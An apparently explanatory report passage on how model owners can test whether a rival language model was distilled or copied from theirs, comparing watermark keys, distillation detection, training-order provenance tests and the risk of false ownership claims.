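The weaker test has the same false-positive rate as the stronger one, but it flags fewer copies than innocent models. A p-value of 0.001 therefore doesn't mean that the suspect is 99.9% likely to be a copy. A positive result multiplies the odds of copying by the detection power divided by the false-positive rate, which is 450 for the stronger test and 13 for the weaker one. If account records already put the probability of copying at 50%, a positive result would raise it to 99.8% with the stronger test and 93% with the weaker one.

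These figures are based on a false-positive rate of 0.1% for the provider's own key, but Chang and colleagues guarantee that rate only on average over random keys. They had 129 sets of answers from clean models to test each key on. A key with no false alarms in 129 independent tests could still have a true rate of about 2%. If the rate were 1%, the audit would flag 1.9 innocent models alongside the 4.5 copies, so only 70% of flagged models would be copies.

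A provider can screen its keys before using them. *TextSeal* (2026) checked statistically that the scores its keys produce on unwatermarked text follow the expected distribution. The owner would have to screen the decoy keys the same way, because the decoy-key test assumes that nothing distinguishes the decoys from the real key.

A model that passes the audit may still be a copy. Before the audit, each model had a 5% chance of being one, and passing even the stronger test lowers this only to 2.8%. Real copies may also be harder to detect than those in the experiments. Further training on clean code and science made the stronger test no better than chance, so passing it would not be evidence that such a model is original. Chang and colleagues also report, from a supplementary experiment, that rewriting the teacher's answers before training hid the trace from tests that use only text.

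### Evidence without a planted mark

Some models identify themselves as a rival's product. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found confusion about identity in seven of 27 language models. Spark, from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to name OpenAI as its developer, and Google's Gemini-Pro identified itself in Chinese as Baidu's Wenxin. *Just Ask* (2026) reported that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. In *STEMMA* (2026), the usual false answers were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

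A student model could learn to claim another model's identity from its teacher, but also from web pages that quote famous chatbots. Li and colleagues attribute these mistaken claims to hallucination, because the confused models' answers differed greatly from those of the models they claimed to be. That difference is good evidence against simple rebranding but weaker evidence against distillation, since a student trained partly on a rival's answers could still write quite differently.

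In 2021, Maini, Yaghini and Papernot proposed dataset inference, which tests a suspect model for traces of the owner's training data. A classifier tends to place the examples it trained on further from the boundaries between classes than other examples, and a copy may inherit this pattern. The owner therefore checks whether the suspect model places the owner's training data further from its boundaries than public data that the original model was not trained on.

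Szyller and colleagues later showed that the method can flag innocent models trained on similar data. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes that result and reports measurements on three image datasets. In all three, the highest-scoring innocent model scored above the lowest-scoring copy, so no threshold could have separated the two groups. On CIFAR-10, the scores were 90% and 73%.

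Ordinary membership tests do badly on distilled language models too. In *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025), five of them scored between 0.44 and 0.47 at recognising distillation data, where guessing would score 0.5. The paper's own method scored 0.86.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, instead compare the suspect with an earlier version of itself. For each possible teacher, they compute

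score = (earlier version's loss on the teacher's answers) − (suspect's loss on the same answers),

where a lower loss means that a model predicts the answers better. If the loss falls from 1.2 to 0.9 on one teacher's answers and from 1.2 to 1.1 on another's, the scores are 0.3 and 0.1. The method accuses the top-scoring teacher if its lead over the runner-up is clearly above a threshold that the researchers set using models of known origin.

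When the true teacher was known to be among four candidates, the method identified it for all 19 of the researchers' own student models. The method was less reliable when it had to decide whether any candidate was the teacher. It detected 13 of the 19 students, made up of all 12 whose teachers were reasoning models and one of the seven whose teacher was Llama 3.3. To measure false alarms, the researchers removed the true teacher from the list and checked whether the method named another model. It did so for none of the 19 students when other students of the same teacher had been used to set the threshold, and for five when no students of that teacher had been used. Every model in this check had a teacher, so the check doesn't measure how often the method would name a teacher for a model that had none.

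The method ranked DeepSeek-R1 as the most likely teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a model of unknown origin, and put OpenAI's o1 near the top for DeepSeek-R1 itself. Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, call these results preliminary because the candidates may have learned from each other. The test also needs the suspect's probabilities and the teacher's reasoning. It identified none of DeepSeek-R1's students when it had only DeepSeek-R1's final answers. An owner could give an auditor its model's full reasoning, but that may not help if the copier saw only summaries and so trained on different text.

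*Poster* (Chen and Du, 2026) calibrates a similar test by training two sets of comparison models, one on the teacher's reasoning and the other only on reference answers. The test caught every distilled Llama-3.2-3B suspect at a significance level of 0.02. At that level, the audit of 200 models would flag about four innocent models along with the 10 copies. An innocent model that had learned from the reasoning of a model other than the teacher might be more likely to be flagged, since neither comparison set contains such a model.

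### Tests of shared origin

Statistical tests can show much more conclusively that one model derives from another's weights. The test in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of the owner's training data. Models memorize examples from late in training slightly better than earlier ones, so a derivative should assign higher probabilities to the later examples. The test measures the correlation between the probabilities the suspected copy assigns to the examples and their positions in the training order.

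If the owner shuffled the data randomly, an unrelated model can match the order only by chance. The false-positive rate can therefore be calculated exactly, whatever data the unrelated model trained on. The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but even a correlation of 0.01 over a million examples is about ten standard deviations from zero. Across more than 40 derivatives of the open Pythia and OLMo models, the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The test also works when a service returns only text, because the owner can estimate the probabilities from its answers.

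An auditor with access to both models' weights can compare them directly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) tests whether two models began training from separate random weights. Its test correctly identified every related pair among 210 pairs of open models.

Neither method's experiments included a student that learned only from a teacher's answers. Such a student can start from its own random weights, so it could pick up a trace of the teacher's training order only through those answers. Text written by the original model carries such a trace. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested whether text from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was more probable under that model than under versions that saw the last part of the training data in a different order. With 640 tokens, the median p-value was about 0.001. A second test, which doesn't require retrained versions, needed 6.4 million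 tokens from a Pythia model to reach a p-value of 0.002. Neither result shows that a student would inherit the trace. For copying through a chatbot, a watermark is more suitable than these tests, which are suited to stolen or relabelled weights.

The next table ranks the evidence by how easily an innocent developer's model could produce it, with the easiest first. The ranking is a judgement, because nobody has run all these tests on the same models.

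| Evidence | Innocent explanation | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| The model names a rival as its maker | Web text about well-known chatbots | About a quarter of models in two surveys |
| Dataset inference | Training on similar data | Some innocent models scored above copies |
| The model predicts a rival's reasoning unusually well | Training on a related model's answers, or on published ones | Wrong teacher accused in 0 or 5 of 19 cases, depending on calibration |
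| The answers show a trace of the secret key | Training on published watermarked text, or a key that misfires | 0.1% false positives on average over keys, at the strictest setting |
| The model shares training order or starting weights | Permitted use of openly released weights | Exact false-positive rates, often with p-values below 10⁻⁸ |

Similar answers alone are weak evidence that one model was copied from another. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models with similar training data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative.

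### False ownership claims

All these tests can mislead if the accuser is dishonest. In the decoy-key test, one of the 1,000 keys always ranks first, even for a model that wasn't copied. An accuser who chose the key after seeing the suspect model's answers could pick that one and report a p-value of 0.001 for any model.

The owner can prevent this by committing to the key in advance, as Adi and colleagues did with their trigger pictures. The owner publishes a cryptographic hash of the key combined with a long random number on a dated public record. In 2023, Liu and colleagues knew of no model with a dated commitment.

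They also showed that a commitment isn't enough, because an accuser can prepare evidence against models that don't exist yet. The accuser alters photographs slightly so that its own classifier mislabels them. Such changes often make other classifiers mislabel the photographs too. The accuser then registers the photographs and wrong labels as a secret trigger and waits for a competitor to release a model.

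Liu and colleagues made false claims of this kind under six ownership schemes, including those of Adi and colleagues and Jia and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, an independently trained model with a different design and training data matched 94% of the false triggers under Adi and colleagues' scheme, exceeding a strict threshold of 48%. Amazon's commercial Rekognition service matched 68%, where the strict threshold was 59%. Training ten helper models took about three hours, and preparing the CIFAR-10 triggers took about another 14 minutes. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports that three existing fingerprinting methods are vulnerable to similar claims.

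The owner of a text watermark could cheat similarly by committing to one of the few keys that often produce false positives on clean models.

The remedy Liu and colleagues consider more effective is for a judge to train several independent models and reject any evidence that implicates them too. Alternatively, the judge can generate the triggers. Training independent models at the scale of Claude or GPT would be far too expensive for this, but an auditor can test a watermark key on existing clean models and compare it with decoys. An audit could combine these remedies as follows:

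1. Before the provider uses a key, a neutral auditor draws it at random, checks it on clean models and publishes a commitment to it.
2. When a dispute arises, the auditor names the subject and the threshold, then collects the suspect's answers. The accuser can't supply these answers, because it could pass off its own model's text as the suspect's.
3. The auditor has the teacher write answers under the real key and 999 decoys, and an analyst ranks all 1,000 without knowing which is real.
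4. The auditor opens the commitment and reads off the real key's rank.

This procedure doesn't rule out innocent contamination, or an outsider spoofing the watermark and planting the text where the suspect model's developer would collect it.

### What the owner has to reveal

How much an owner must reveal depends on the test and on whether a court or regulator accepts a confidential auditor. The auditor needs the key to run Xu and colleagues' test, because the key determines which tokens count as green. If the other side also receives the key, it can use it to forge the watermark or remove it from future answers. The owner would need a new key for future text, but could still use the old one to test models that finished training before the disclosure, because their developers couldn't have known which tokens to avoid.

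The decoy-key test reveals less because the analyst needs 512 answers written under each key, but not the keys themselves or the watermark's detector. A copier may already have millions of watermarked answers, so another 512 reveal little more. Someone still has to confirm that the real key matches the commitment, but a confidential auditor can do this without showing the key to the suspect. The owner can then reuse the key in the next case.

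Dataset inference depends on private test data. Kuditipudi and colleagues point out that a suspect who obtains this data can evade the test by training on it, so the owner can't rely on the test once the data is public. Their own test doesn't depend on secrecy, so the owner can repeat it after publishing the training order. But many companies don't want to disclose their training data, because of copyright claims and competition. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest revealing the order of only part of it, such as the Wikipedia articles.

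To show deliberate copying, the owner would also need account records like those Anthropic described in February 2026. An auditor could check whether the suspect accounts received answers on the subjects where the watermark appears before the suspected copy was released. These records contain customers' prompts and reveal how the owner detects copiers, so the owner has good reason to keep them confidential.

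An auditor could establish more from the suspected developer's records than from the model owner's. If a court ordered the developer to produce its training files and records of their sources, the auditor could search the files for the teacher model's answers and check whether those answers came from the developer's own accounts, a reseller or a public dataset.
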